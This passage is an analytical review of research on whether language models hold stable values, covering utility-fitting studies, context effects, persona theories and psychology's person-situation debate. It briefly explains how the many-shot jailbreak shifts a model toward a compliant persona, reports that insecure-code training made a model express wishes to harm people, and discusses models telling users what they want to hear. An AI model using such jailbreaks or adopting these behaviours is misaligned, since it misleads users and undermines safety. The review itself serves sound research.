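*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such leanings in 23 language models. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and required the models to choose which of two outcomes, labelled A and B, they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt 10 times at a temperature of 1.0.

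They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. Because the choices weren't fully consistent, they used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome o varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(o), with variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages, relative to the noise, into a probability. If x's average is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If x's average is higher by only 0.2, that falls to about 58%. We should therefore expect some inconsistency, especially when two outcomes are close in value. The formula expresses the trait reading, with μ as the lasting disposition and σ² as the noise.

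Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Larger models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices in test comparisons more accurately. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

The larger models' choices follow something close to a ranking. A utility function with enough adjustable numbers could fit almost any choices, but the Thurstonian model has only 1,000 for the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. If the choices were random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, and no utility function could predict new choices between two options more than about half the time.

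However, the ranking need not reflect values. A model that always preferred the outcome with the more cheerful description would never produce a cycle, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence against shallow explanations like this. They asked models about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and found that larger models gave a lottery a utility closer to the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. This also held when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. A preference for cheerful wording wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

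The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That suggests the rankings aren't only a product of the A-or-B format, though the models still often named something else.

The order of the options affected even strong models' answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favored B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices left out of the fitting.

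That result shows that order effects can coexist with preferences, but it doesn't establish that the models were expressing indifference. They might instead have a small bias toward answering A, which would decide the choice when two outcomes are close in utility but not when they are far apart. Averaging over both orders would then improve the predictions too. On either explanation, forced choices are least informative about close comparisons, which may be why GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities disappeared when Khan and colleagues let it answer "No preference".

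Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether changing the prompt changed the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed questions after long passages of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions. Oh and Demberg found that new labels often reversed the decisions of Llama 2 7B, but they tested a much smaller model and used a different measure. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes range from an asteroid devastating Earth to a large fall in poverty, so the correlation will be high if a model ranks the extremes consistently, even if many close choices flip. These checks are therefore good evidence that the models have stable broad priorities, but weaker evidence that they have a stable view on a question as finely balanced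 as euthanasia.

The fitting procedure also can't distinguish a model's own ranking from that of a persona it has adopted. Mazeika and colleagues prompted a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each simulated politician's choices. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Since a model can evidently produce different rankings when prompted, the one it produces without such a prompt might belong to the model itself or to its default persona.

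### A center that persists across situations

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether anything persists when the situation changes. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, setting each question in 625 backgrounds, for about 150,000 queries per model. The backgrounds combined four circumstances (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. They converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values, so that a cloud of points with a center and a spread represents each model.

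Zhang and colleagues call the movement of a model's answers "swing" and the model's tendency to return to particular stances "rigidity". They argue that the answers swing around a stable center, which they take to be the model's values. They describe each answer as the sum of a baseline from the model's weights, a shift due to the situation, a shift due to any reasoning before the answer, and a remainder. This is close to the formula Y = τ + s(X) + ε, with an added term for reasoning.

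Zhang and colleagues' opening evidence for both swing and rigidity comes from the emoji-prediction test, not from value questions. They measured rigidity by subtracting how often a model's answers were correct from how often it repeated its most common answer. The gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3, so the models often settled on a wrong emoji. But a model can do that because it is bad at predicting emojis. This measure is also hard to apply to contested value questions, which have no answer key.

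The survey results are more relevant. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller total variance in their value scores than any national group surveyed. Zhang and colleagues infer that models' values have "crystallized" into a narrow core. However, the human variance measures differences between people in a country, while the model variance measures differences between one model's answers across 625 backgrounds. People who disagree with each other could each be extremely consistent, so a country's high variance doesn't show that its individuals are inconsistent. A better comparison would put one person through the same 625 backgrounds.

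The models' spreads also differed widely. Among the representative models, they ranged from 0.064 for GLM-4-9B to 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6, more than seven times as large. The spread was 0.116 for GPT-4o, 0.150 for GPT-5 and 0.453 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues give an average of 0.159 for the closed models, but this matches their individual figures only if we leave out Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the average is about 0.186, compared with 0.110 for the open models.

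Since every model answered the same questions with the same backgrounds, vague wording alone can't explain the differences between models, just as it couldn't explain the differences between voters. But a small spread doesn't necessarily indicate firmer values. A weak model might give similar answers everywhere because it fails to take the background into account, while a stronger one adapts its answers to the imagined circumstances. The spread is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues measured it on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, made with a technique that keeps similar profiles close together but can distort larger distances.

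Much of the variation was systematic. A statistical model of the effects of situation and reasoning explained about 60% of the variance in value scores on average. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while those for universalism (concern for all people and nature) and benevolence (concern for those close to us) hardly changed. This supports the trait reading for universalism and benevolence, but less so for the other values, because variation that follows the situation isn't noise, and the center of the scores depends on which backgrounds the researchers chose.

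Some centers were also easy to move on purpose. A prompt designed to raise the importance of power increased the power score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 0.44 to 0.85, whereas similar prompts barely changed its score for tradition. A lasting disposition could survive such an instruction, as an actor's values survive a role, but then the model's answers under instruction are poor evidence of that disposition. Centers also shifted between successive versions of a model, so any stable values would belong to a particular version rather than to GPT or Claude in general.

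The scores also may not measure the values they are named after. Zhang and colleagues asked five language models which of Schwartz's values each survey question reflects. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, though benevolence seems a more natural choice. A stable center on such a scale could therefore reflect a real and lasting tendency other than the one the scale's label suggests.

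### One goal behind many answers

On the trait reading, varying answers can come from a stable goal rather than from noise. A doctor who aims to make every patient well may prescribe different drugs to different patients. One of the replies that Goldstein and Levinstein sketch is that a language model's varied answers could likewise serve one goal, such as pleasing the user.

Suppose a model wants to please whoever it is talking to. If a user mentions volunteering for a group that campaigns for assisted dying, the model infers that the user would like it to call euthanasia acceptable, and it does. If another user mentions a religious objection, the model infers the opposite and calls euthanasia unacceptable. The answers contradict each other, but the model has the same desire in both cases and only its belief about the user differs. Post-training gives some reason to expect such a desire,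 because developers reward models for responses that people rate highly.

This explanation could easily become empty. If we attribute every possible answer to a desire to please the user, we have only redescribed the model's behavior, as we would by saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. To avoid this, we have to determine what would please the user without looking at the model's answer. We could then predict that the answer will change when the prompt reveals the user's opinion and will stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

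The second prediction already conflicts with some evidence. Users aren't more pleased by an answer because it was listed first, so a desire to please can't explain option-order effects unless we add a separate bias. It also struggles to explain refusals, since a user who asks for something harmful is unlikely to be pleased by a lecture. A defender could say that the model aims to please its developers, or people in general, but each of these revisions needs its own test. A desire to please better explains changes that follow clues about the user, such as when a model reverses its answer after someone asks "Are you sure?"

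Even if the explanation is right, it may not show that the model has the value a tester wanted to attribute to it. A model that tells every user what they want to hear about euthanasia stably values approval but has no stable view of euthanasia. Averaging its answers would not reveal one either. If 70% of its users favored legal euthanasia and made that clear, the model would answer in favor about 70% of the time, and that steady average would reflect its users' opinions.

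## The case that values belong to contexts or personas

On the state reading, a model that calls euthanasia acceptable with one user and unacceptable with another may favor it in one conversation and oppose it in the other, without a single view behind both answers. This claim does more than redescribe the answers only if the changes follow some pattern. Psychologists argued for decades over whether people's behavior shows such a pattern.

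### The dispute over persons and situations

In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed studies that had measured the same people's behavior in different situations, including research from the 1920s on moral character. According to *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004), he consistently found that behavior in one situation correlated with behavior in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. For example, the most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative person in a seminar. Many psychologists concluded from such results that personality traits don't exist.

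Others responded by averaging each person's behavior over many situations, which makes the measured differences between people much more reliable. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accepted those averages but argued that they discard information. Climate averages, in their comparison, correctly show that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles but can't explain changes in the weather. On their theory, a person is distinctive partly because of a stable set of if–then patterns, such as doing X if A happens but Y if B happens.

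Their main evidence came from children aged 7 to 13 at a summer camp, whom researchers watched for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. The researchers recorded behavior such as verbal aggression in five situations, including teasing by another child and praise from an adult. They then scored each child against the norm for each situation to remove the reactions that the children shared, and checked whether the remaining pattern recurred on other occasions. One child was far more aggressive than the others after an adult's warning but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. A second child was most aggressive after friendly approaches.

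If these differences had been noise, the patterns from the two sets of occasions would have correlated at zero on average. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. The patterns were therefore real, but too weak to predict a child's every reaction.

In research published in 2001, Fleeson asked people to rate their current behavior several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to another than average behavior varied from person to person. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another. Fleeson concluded that we should think of a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with a wide spread and a stable center. In *Whole Trait Theory* (2014), Fleeson and Jayawickreme added that a theory of traits should explain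 how people come to react differently to different situations.

Suppose model A answers "yes" to the euthanasia question 80% of the time when writing school essays and 40% of the time when writing news articles, while model B does the opposite. Mischel's 1968 review would lead us to expect results like this, where we can't use the models' ranking in essays to predict which says "yes" more often in news articles. Fleeson would describe each model as having a wide distribution centered on 60%, and would expect a new batch with the same mix of tasks to average about 60% again. Mischel and Shoda would say that this average hides the only difference between the models, and would check whether the opposite patterns recur in new essays and articles.

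All of these descriptions treat the model as one individual. The strongest version of the state reading adds that the essay writer and the news writer are separate bearers of values. Psychologists rarely divide a person this way, even though people also express themselves differently in different settings. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) used software to infer 26 psychological characteristics, including Schwartz's ten values, from the posts of 1,667 Reddit users, each in three communities. About 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person. But that share includes measurement error, which may be large, because the study's two methods of scoring a characteristic correlated at only 0.06 on average.

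### Characters and the Assistant

The way language models produce text gives a better reason to distinguish several bearers of values. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot as playing a character. A base model continues a text in whatever way its training data makes likely. If the text begins with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, the model is likely to continue with what such an assistant would say. The user's messages can extend or override that description, so the character may change during the conversation.

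Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot without hidden notes only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. When it names an object, the user can regenerate the reply and sometimes get a different object that fits equally well. Similarly, a model that says "yes" when asked if it supports euthanasia may not have been playing a supporter before it answered. But once "yes" is in the transcript, later answers should tend to fit it. If this account is right, a model's answers should agree more within a conversation than between conversations.

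The role-play account supports the no-stable-value view at least as much as the state reading. Shanahan and colleagues hold that the underlying system has no preferences or goals of its own, and that a convincingly played character only appears to have them. They call this "role-play all the way down". However, they were writing mainly about base models. They also noted that a chatbot playing twenty questions could keep a hidden record of its chosen object, and today's reasoning models do write notes before answering.

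Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, give post-training a larger role. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they propose that a network learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute goals and values to the Assistant, as we do to characters in a novel, but that it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network itself.

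This theory helps explain why narrow training can have broad effects. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that inserting security flaws is evidence of a malicious character, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a character in general. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change doesn't occur, presumably because writing it on request isn't a sign of malice. If the model had only a collection of separate habits, each tied to its own kind of prompt, neither result would obviously follow.

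Other work suggests that the Assistant draws on the same internal mechanisms as other characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training models only on third-person stories about people can give the Assistant the characters' traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits. It reports that directions extracted early in pre-training can still be used to strengthen or weaken those traits after post-training. These results concern where the Assistant's traits come from, though, and a character that gets its traits this way could be either steady or changeable.

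Marks and colleagues formally describe post-training as producing a probability distribution over possible Assistants, rather than one consistent persona. The context of a conversation then updates that distribution. They use this updating to explain the many-shot jailbreak, a known attack that fills the prompt with sample exchanges in which the Assistant complies with dangerous requests. Suppose the network initially gives a probability of 99% to an Assistant that refuses dangerous requests and 1% to one that complies with everything. Suppose also that the compliant version is three times as likely as the refusing one to produce each sample exchange. After five exchanges, the odds are 3<sup>5</sup> to 99, or 243 to 99, in favor of the compliant version, a probability of about 71%.

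The theory is therefore compatible with both the trait and state readings. If the distribution is narrow, almost every conversation involves the same Assistant with the same values, as on the trait reading, but if it is wide, different contexts produce Assistants with different values.

An early experiment suggests that post-training narrows the distribution. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 19 open models chat about grammar, jokes, poetry, history or chess before answering a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. They correlated each model's ranking of the values after one topic with its ranking after another. The average correlation was 0.17 for the base version of LLaMA-2-70B, 0.47 for its chat version, and 0.84 for Mixtral-Instruct, the most stable model. Every tuned model was more stable than its base version. However, base models are worse at answering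 questionnaires, which would lower their scores whatever their values.

Kovač and colleagues also asked the models to play real people and fictional characters, such as Gandalf. They checked whether the characters kept the same ranking on each value when the topic changed, for instance whether Gandalf stayed more benevolent than another character when the topic went from jokes to chess. The highest correlation was 0.42 for fictional characters and 0.51 for real people. In studies of actual people, the same measure was 0.57 over two years of childhood and 0.66 over eight years of early adulthood. Assigning a persona did not produce steady values in those models, which are now several generations old. If the same were true of current models, it would be a problem for the view that values belong to personas.

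One could avoid the problem by defining personas so that their values are always stable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and requires its values to be consistent even when its behavior is not. On that definition, a model that expresses new values has changed persona. But then we need evidence of the change besides the new values themselves.

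### A separate agent in each conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein sketch a version of the state reading that doesn't depend on personas. Under this proposal, a user who asks a model for poetry one day and opens a new conversation to play chess the next has dealt with two agents. The chess-playing agent doesn't care about poetry but wants to win the game, and this desire helps explain a long series of difficult moves. Each conversation is consistent enough to have desires, even if the model as a whole is not.

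Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, offer some support for drawing the boundary there. When a model computes the next token, it uses both the earlier tokens and stored results from processing them. By their count, a prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such connections (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). They argue that these connections give a conversation much more psychological continuity than its transcript alone would. They also take seriously two candidates involving personas, one tied to a single conversation and one to the model in general, because research has found coherent personas that recur across unrelated contexts.

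But these connections only show that information persists through a conversation, and preferences might not. If a model supports euthanasia in its third reply and opposes it in its tenth, without any new argument, the conversation doesn't contain one agent with a settled view.

Dividing a model into many agents also makes each attribution less useful. Beckmann and Butlin describe an interpretationist criterion, from work by Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, that we should look for entities whose behavior we can predict from a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. Suppose a tester asks the euthanasia question in 100 new conversations and gets 60 "yes" answers. Under the proposal, there would be 60 agents that approve and 40 that disapprove, each of which made one choice and then ceased to exist. We can't predict anything from these attributions,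 but we can at least predict the next 100 conversations from the fact that the model answers "yes" about 60% of the time.

The proposal works better for chess games and long coding tasks, where one agent makes many choices, than for isolated survey questions, which supply much of the evidence of instability. Even in a chess game, the desire to win ends with the conversation, so it is a lasting tendency only if it returns whenever someone starts a new game. If it does return, the context seems to matter more than the particular conversation.

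### The same choices in five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences change with the task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same choices in five settings: no task, news article, Reddit post, school essay and vlog script. A line before each choice named the task, and a line after it told the model to reason within that task for up to 768 tokens before picking A or B. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

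About half of the choices compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people, and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The researchers compared the tasks two at a time and found a significant difference in 37% of these comparisons across the five models. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold, so the task mattered. Changing the temperature made a significant difference only about as often as chance would.

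For the other half, Trhlik and colleagues used a version of Mazeika and colleagues' utility-fitting method. For each task, they fitted a separate set of utilities to choices among 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, and the power and survival of AI systems.

| Model | Comparisons of countries that differed between tasks | Outcomes that changed rank between at least two tasks | Median change in exchange rates across tasks |
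|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 44% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 60% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3-30B | 35% | 70% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 60% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 3.68-fold |

The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks. Rankings correlated at 0.96 on average, largely because the models agreed on broad priorities, such as putting saved lives above money and money above debt. Even so, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. Five tasks make ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to change. In a typical pair, only about 22% of outcomes changed significantly, and the average movement was 2.5 places out of 50.

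Small movements can still reverse important comparisons. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death, for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three settings. A safety tester who used only the bare question would have missed these reversals.

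The exchange rates also changed. If a model's utilities for saving a life in two regions are 2 and 1 when it writes news, one life counts twice as much as the other. If the utilities are 2.5 and 0.5 when it writes a Reddit post, the ratio is 5, and the exchange rate has changed 2.5-fold. The actual median change between the lowest and highest rates was 2.47-fold, averaged over the five models. Some of this must be sampling error, which widens the gap between the highest and lowest of any five estimates. The most extreme changes, which exceeded 100-fold for one model, mean little, because a ratio can become very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

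On the subjective questions, all five models favored richer countries (the "Global North") more under the bare question than they did on average across the five settings, and favored the Global South more in vlog scripts. Three of the models leaned toward the Global South overall. The models' reasoning also read more like a formal essay, with more hedging, under the bare question.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the small Llama model the least. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's value scores had one of the larger spreads. Five models are too few to establish that more capable models are more sensitive to context. But if they are, this needn't conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences, since a model's preferences can be highly coherent within each task but differ between tasks.

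### Ruling out invented agents

The state reading could explain away any inconsistency, even an option-order effect, by assuming a separate agent for each kind of prompt. To prevent this, a tester has to choose the contexts before seeing the answers. The tester then has to show that the preferences found in each context predict new answers there better than a single set of preferences based on all contexts.

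Trhlik and colleagues meet part of this standard. They chose common writing tasks in advance, and the differences between tasks were larger than repeated sampling could explain. Rewording the prompts rarely changed Llama-3.3-70B's country preferences. A harder test would estimate a model's priorities from one set of news articles and use them to predict its choices in articles on other subjects. A single ranking would probably predict lopsided choices almost as well, given the overall correlation of 0.96, so the test would need to compare predictions on close choices.

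How the tester describes a context also matters. Mischel and Shoda warn that researchers who define situations by features that mean little to the people they study shouldn't expect to find stable patterns. They also note that we can learn little about behavior elsewhere from a pattern tied to a particular activity, such as woodworking, whereas criticism or teasing can occur almost anywhere. At the camp, they found suitable features by asking children and staff to describe other children and noting the conditions that came up, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses".

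Writing a Reddit post combines an informal style, a public audience and a community with its own opinions, any of which might have caused the changes. If the informal style was responsible, a casual email should have a similar effect. Until someone tests these features separately, we can't predict much about other contexts from the Reddit results.

The changes may also reflect the model's guess about what its user wants, a possibility that Trhlik and colleagues leave open. A model that writes a vlog script is partly a ghostwriter, and we don't usually attribute a speech's opinions to its ghostwriter. Speaking for the user can't be the whole explanation, though. Only the vlog task forced the model to do that, but the Reddit post changed the utility rankings most. A guess about what Reddit readers like could also change the rankings.

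A tester could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the vlog task and changing what the prompt says about the host. If the model's ranking of countries follows the host's stated opinions, the ranking is the host's. If the ranking stays the same when the host asks for the model's honest judgment, or when the host holds the opposite opinions, that would be better evidence that the model has its own preference whenever it writes vlogs.

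### Whether an if–then pattern belongs to the whole model

Suppose such tests confirmed that a model reliably ranks outcomes one way in school essays and another way in news articles. The same weights would produce both rankings, so the pattern itself would be a lasting property of the model. Mischel and Shoda similarly treat a person's if–then patterns as expressions of a single personality.

Their theory distinguishes the pattern from a person's values. It includes goals and values among the lasting parts of a personality, along with ways of interpreting situations, expectations, emotions and skills. Different situations activate different parts, so someone can act differently without any change in what they care about. A model might likewise give lasting weight to both personal freedom and protecting vulnerable people. It could then favor euthanasia in an essay about a patient's right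 to choose and oppose it in an article about pressure on frail patients. A defender of the trait reading can accept all of this by treating both the model's average response and its characteristic responses to different situations as part of its disposition.

Different models share some responses to context. All five models in Trhlik and colleagues' study moved toward the Global South when writing vlogs. Mischel and Shoda's method would subtract a shift like this, just as it subtracts the difference in cheerfulness between parties and funerals that nearly everyone shows. Harry and Feng also separate the responses everyone has to a situation from those specific to one person. A shared shift could still express a value, since people also have many values in common. But it may instead come from what the models' training texts associate with vlogs, which is the kind of explanation Trhlik and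 colleagues favor.

The two readings differ more when contexts produce conflicting priorities. For example, the model that simulated politicians for Mazeika and colleagues had very different utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump. It would be hard to derive both from one set of political values. A willingness to play whatever part the user requests could explain both, but that is not a political value. The state reading describes this case better, because each set of priorities belongs to a persona. The writing tasks, however, had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. One set of broad priorities, adjusted for context, explains most of those results, so there is little need to suppose that a different agent writes the news.

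## Whether instability on contested questions means uncertainty or no value

The priorities that models keep across tasks, such as putting lives above money, are mostly ones that nearly everyone shares. On a contested question such as euthanasia, a thoughtful person who finds the arguments evenly matched might say "yes" one day and "no" the next. If a model's answers vary for the same reason, it may have stable values that support opposite answers.

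### Where answers vary most

Moore and colleagues compared models' answers on controversial and uncontroversial topics. They had GPT-4 list topics of both kinds for the United States, China, Germany and Japan, and write questions about each. With paraphrases and translations, this produced more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. The researchers then measured how similar a model's answers were across paraphrases of one question, across different questions on one topic, between multiple-choice answers and free-form arguments, and across four languages. They also recruited 165 people, of whom 84 answered several questions on a topic and 81 answered paraphrases. These participants saw only the controversial American topics, in English.

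Chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics in every country and language. Across different questions on one topic, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent when the topic was uncontroversial, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. On the controversial American topics, consistency varied widely by topic. The scores below measure inconsistency across questions on the same topic, from 0 to a maximum of about 0.46.

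| Respondent | Average score | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base version | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The chat version of Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. The base version scored about 0.2 and 0.1, so it was more consistent overall and differed less between the two topics. Post-training seems to have given the model a more human pattern, with consistent answers on some topics and varied answers on others.

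In the Stanford HAI article *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Moore concluded from these results that models are "incredibly inconsistent on controversial topics" and that "we shouldn't be ascribing these kinds of values to them."

The euthanasia score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The five questions on the topic include whether euthanasia should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. A supporter of legal euthanasia can sensibly say "yes" to both, but the study scores each answer as supporting or opposing euthanasia, so it would presumably count these two as a contradiction. A model that said "yes" to all five questions would get nearly the maximum score for inconsistency. By contrast, "yes" supports women's rights in all four questions on that topic.

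The same problem affects the comparison between controversial and uncontroversial topics. "Yes" meant support in 65% of the questions on controversial American topics and in 94% of those on uncontroversial ones. A model that tends to answer "yes" would look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, whatever its values. Paraphrases avoid this problem because they all have the same meaning. Models were also more consistent across paraphrases on uncontroversial topics, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

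Models also gave consistent answers on some contested topics. Income inequality was among the four American topics with the most consistent answers, even though its questions included whether the government should tax the rich more. Moore's advice against attributing values on controversial topics is too broad if it covers topics like this. A model that consistently favors reducing inequality meets the test of consistency on that topic, even if its answers on euthanasia are inconsistent.

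### Two models that both say "yes" half the time

Suppose we ask two models the euthanasia question in ten wordings, many times each. Model A says "yes" half the time under every wording. Model B always says "yes" under five of the wordings and always says "no" under the other five. Both say "yes" 50% of the time overall, but only A looks consistently uncertain, because the wording determines B's answer.

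Moore and colleagues used a measure that separates these cases. They recorded the probability a model gave each answer, found the center of those probabilities across the wordings, and averaged how far each wording's probabilities lay from that center. This is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Model A gives the same probabilities every time, so it scores 0, which means it is perfectly consistent. Model B scores 0.46, the maximum for two options.

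Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had already measured uncertainty and inconsistency separately. They used entropy, which for two options is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when its answers split evenly. If p<sub>z</sub> is the model's distribution of answers under wording z, and p̄ is the average of these distributions over n wordings, then

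H(p̄) = (1/n) Σ H(p<sub>z</sub>) + (1/n) Σ KL(p<sub>z</sub> ‖ p̄)

H is the entropy, and KL measures how far the answers under one wording depart from the average. The first term on the right is uncertainty within each wording, and the second is disagreement between wordings. Both models have a total entropy of 1, which comes entirely from uncertainty within wordings for A (1 + 0) and entirely from disagreement between them for B (0 + 1).

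Scherrer and colleagues gave 28 models 687 moral cases with a clear answer, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous case, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The researchers presented each case in six forms, using three question templates and two orders of the options. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. However, some models had clear preferences in ambiguous cases, and some gave uncertain answers in clear ones because the wording affected them. The researchers found it hard to interpret models that seem to hold a specific belief under each wording but not the same belief across wordings.

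Ambiguity probably increases both kinds of variation. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) tested other models on the same cases and found that in ambiguous ones they were more uncertain and less consistent when the type of question changed. This evidence suggests that a model's divided answers on a hard moral question partly reflect uncertainty and partly how the tester asked. All of these models are several generations old.

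The distinction also means that a base model's greater consistency on this measure is not necessarily a sign of firmer values. A model that gives "support" a probability of 67% on half of the questions and 33% on the rest would score 0.12, the same as the base version of Llama 3. It would lean only weakly each time, so its probabilities could never differ by much. A chat model with much firmer leanings would score as less consistent if just a few of its answers went the other way.

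The comparison with people is uneven for a similar reason. The human participants could answer only "yes" or "no", so someone who leaned slightly one way on one question and slightly the other way on the next would appear to reverse completely. The same shift in a model would register as only a small change. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency. The gap between people and models narrowed when they used a measure that ignored how strongly a model leaned.

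### What uncertainty predicts

If a model's answers vary because it is uncertain, it should give similar odds under every wording. Those odds should change when someone adds a relevant fact or argument, but not when someone relabels the options. If the model can report its own uncertainty, it should express less confidence on the questions where its answers vary and often choose "undecided" when that option is available.

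A random number generator would also pass the test of similar odds, so sensitivity to reasons matters more. Suppose a model answers "yes" 50% of the time about a typical euthanasia case. If it answers "yes" 90% of the time when the patient has asked repeatedly and has weeks to live, and 10% of the time when relatives are pressing the patient to agree, then it gives weight to both the patient's choice and the patient's protection, and these values happen to balance in the typical case. If it answers "yes" 50% of the time in all three cases, nothing suggests that any value is involved.

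*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on several of these predictions. The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. The models rated on a six-point scale how much they resembled the people in 40 short portraits. They also chose between two actions in 1,613 scenarios where two of Schwartz's values conflict. The researchers asked every question ten times and counted how often a model gave more than one answer.

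| Model | Portraits with more than one answer | Scenarios with more than one choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |

This measure is strict. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of giving a different one at least once in ten runs. On the portraits, even a one-point move on the scale counts as a change. The high figures for the portraits are therefore compatible with fairly steady leanings.

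Mistral-7B comes closer to model B. It never changed its rating of a portrait when given the same prompt again, but after minor changes to the prompt it kept its usual rating only about 21% of the time. An uncertain respondent should vary from run to run and be much less sensitive to such small changes.

Llama-3-8B also responded to an option's position, which should have been irrelevant. It tended to choose the second option, so when the researchers swapped the options' contents, it kept its original choice of action in only 36% of cases. Like GPT-4o's tendency to pick A, this could be a way of breaking ties. Adding an "undecided" option would help to test that.

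If the inconsistency reflected uncertainty that the models could recognize, their stated confidence should also have risen with their consistency. But the correlations between the two ranged from −0.36 to 0.30, and most were close to zero. Du and colleagues conclude that much of the variation is random and that these models have no reliable internal mechanism for stable reasoning about values.

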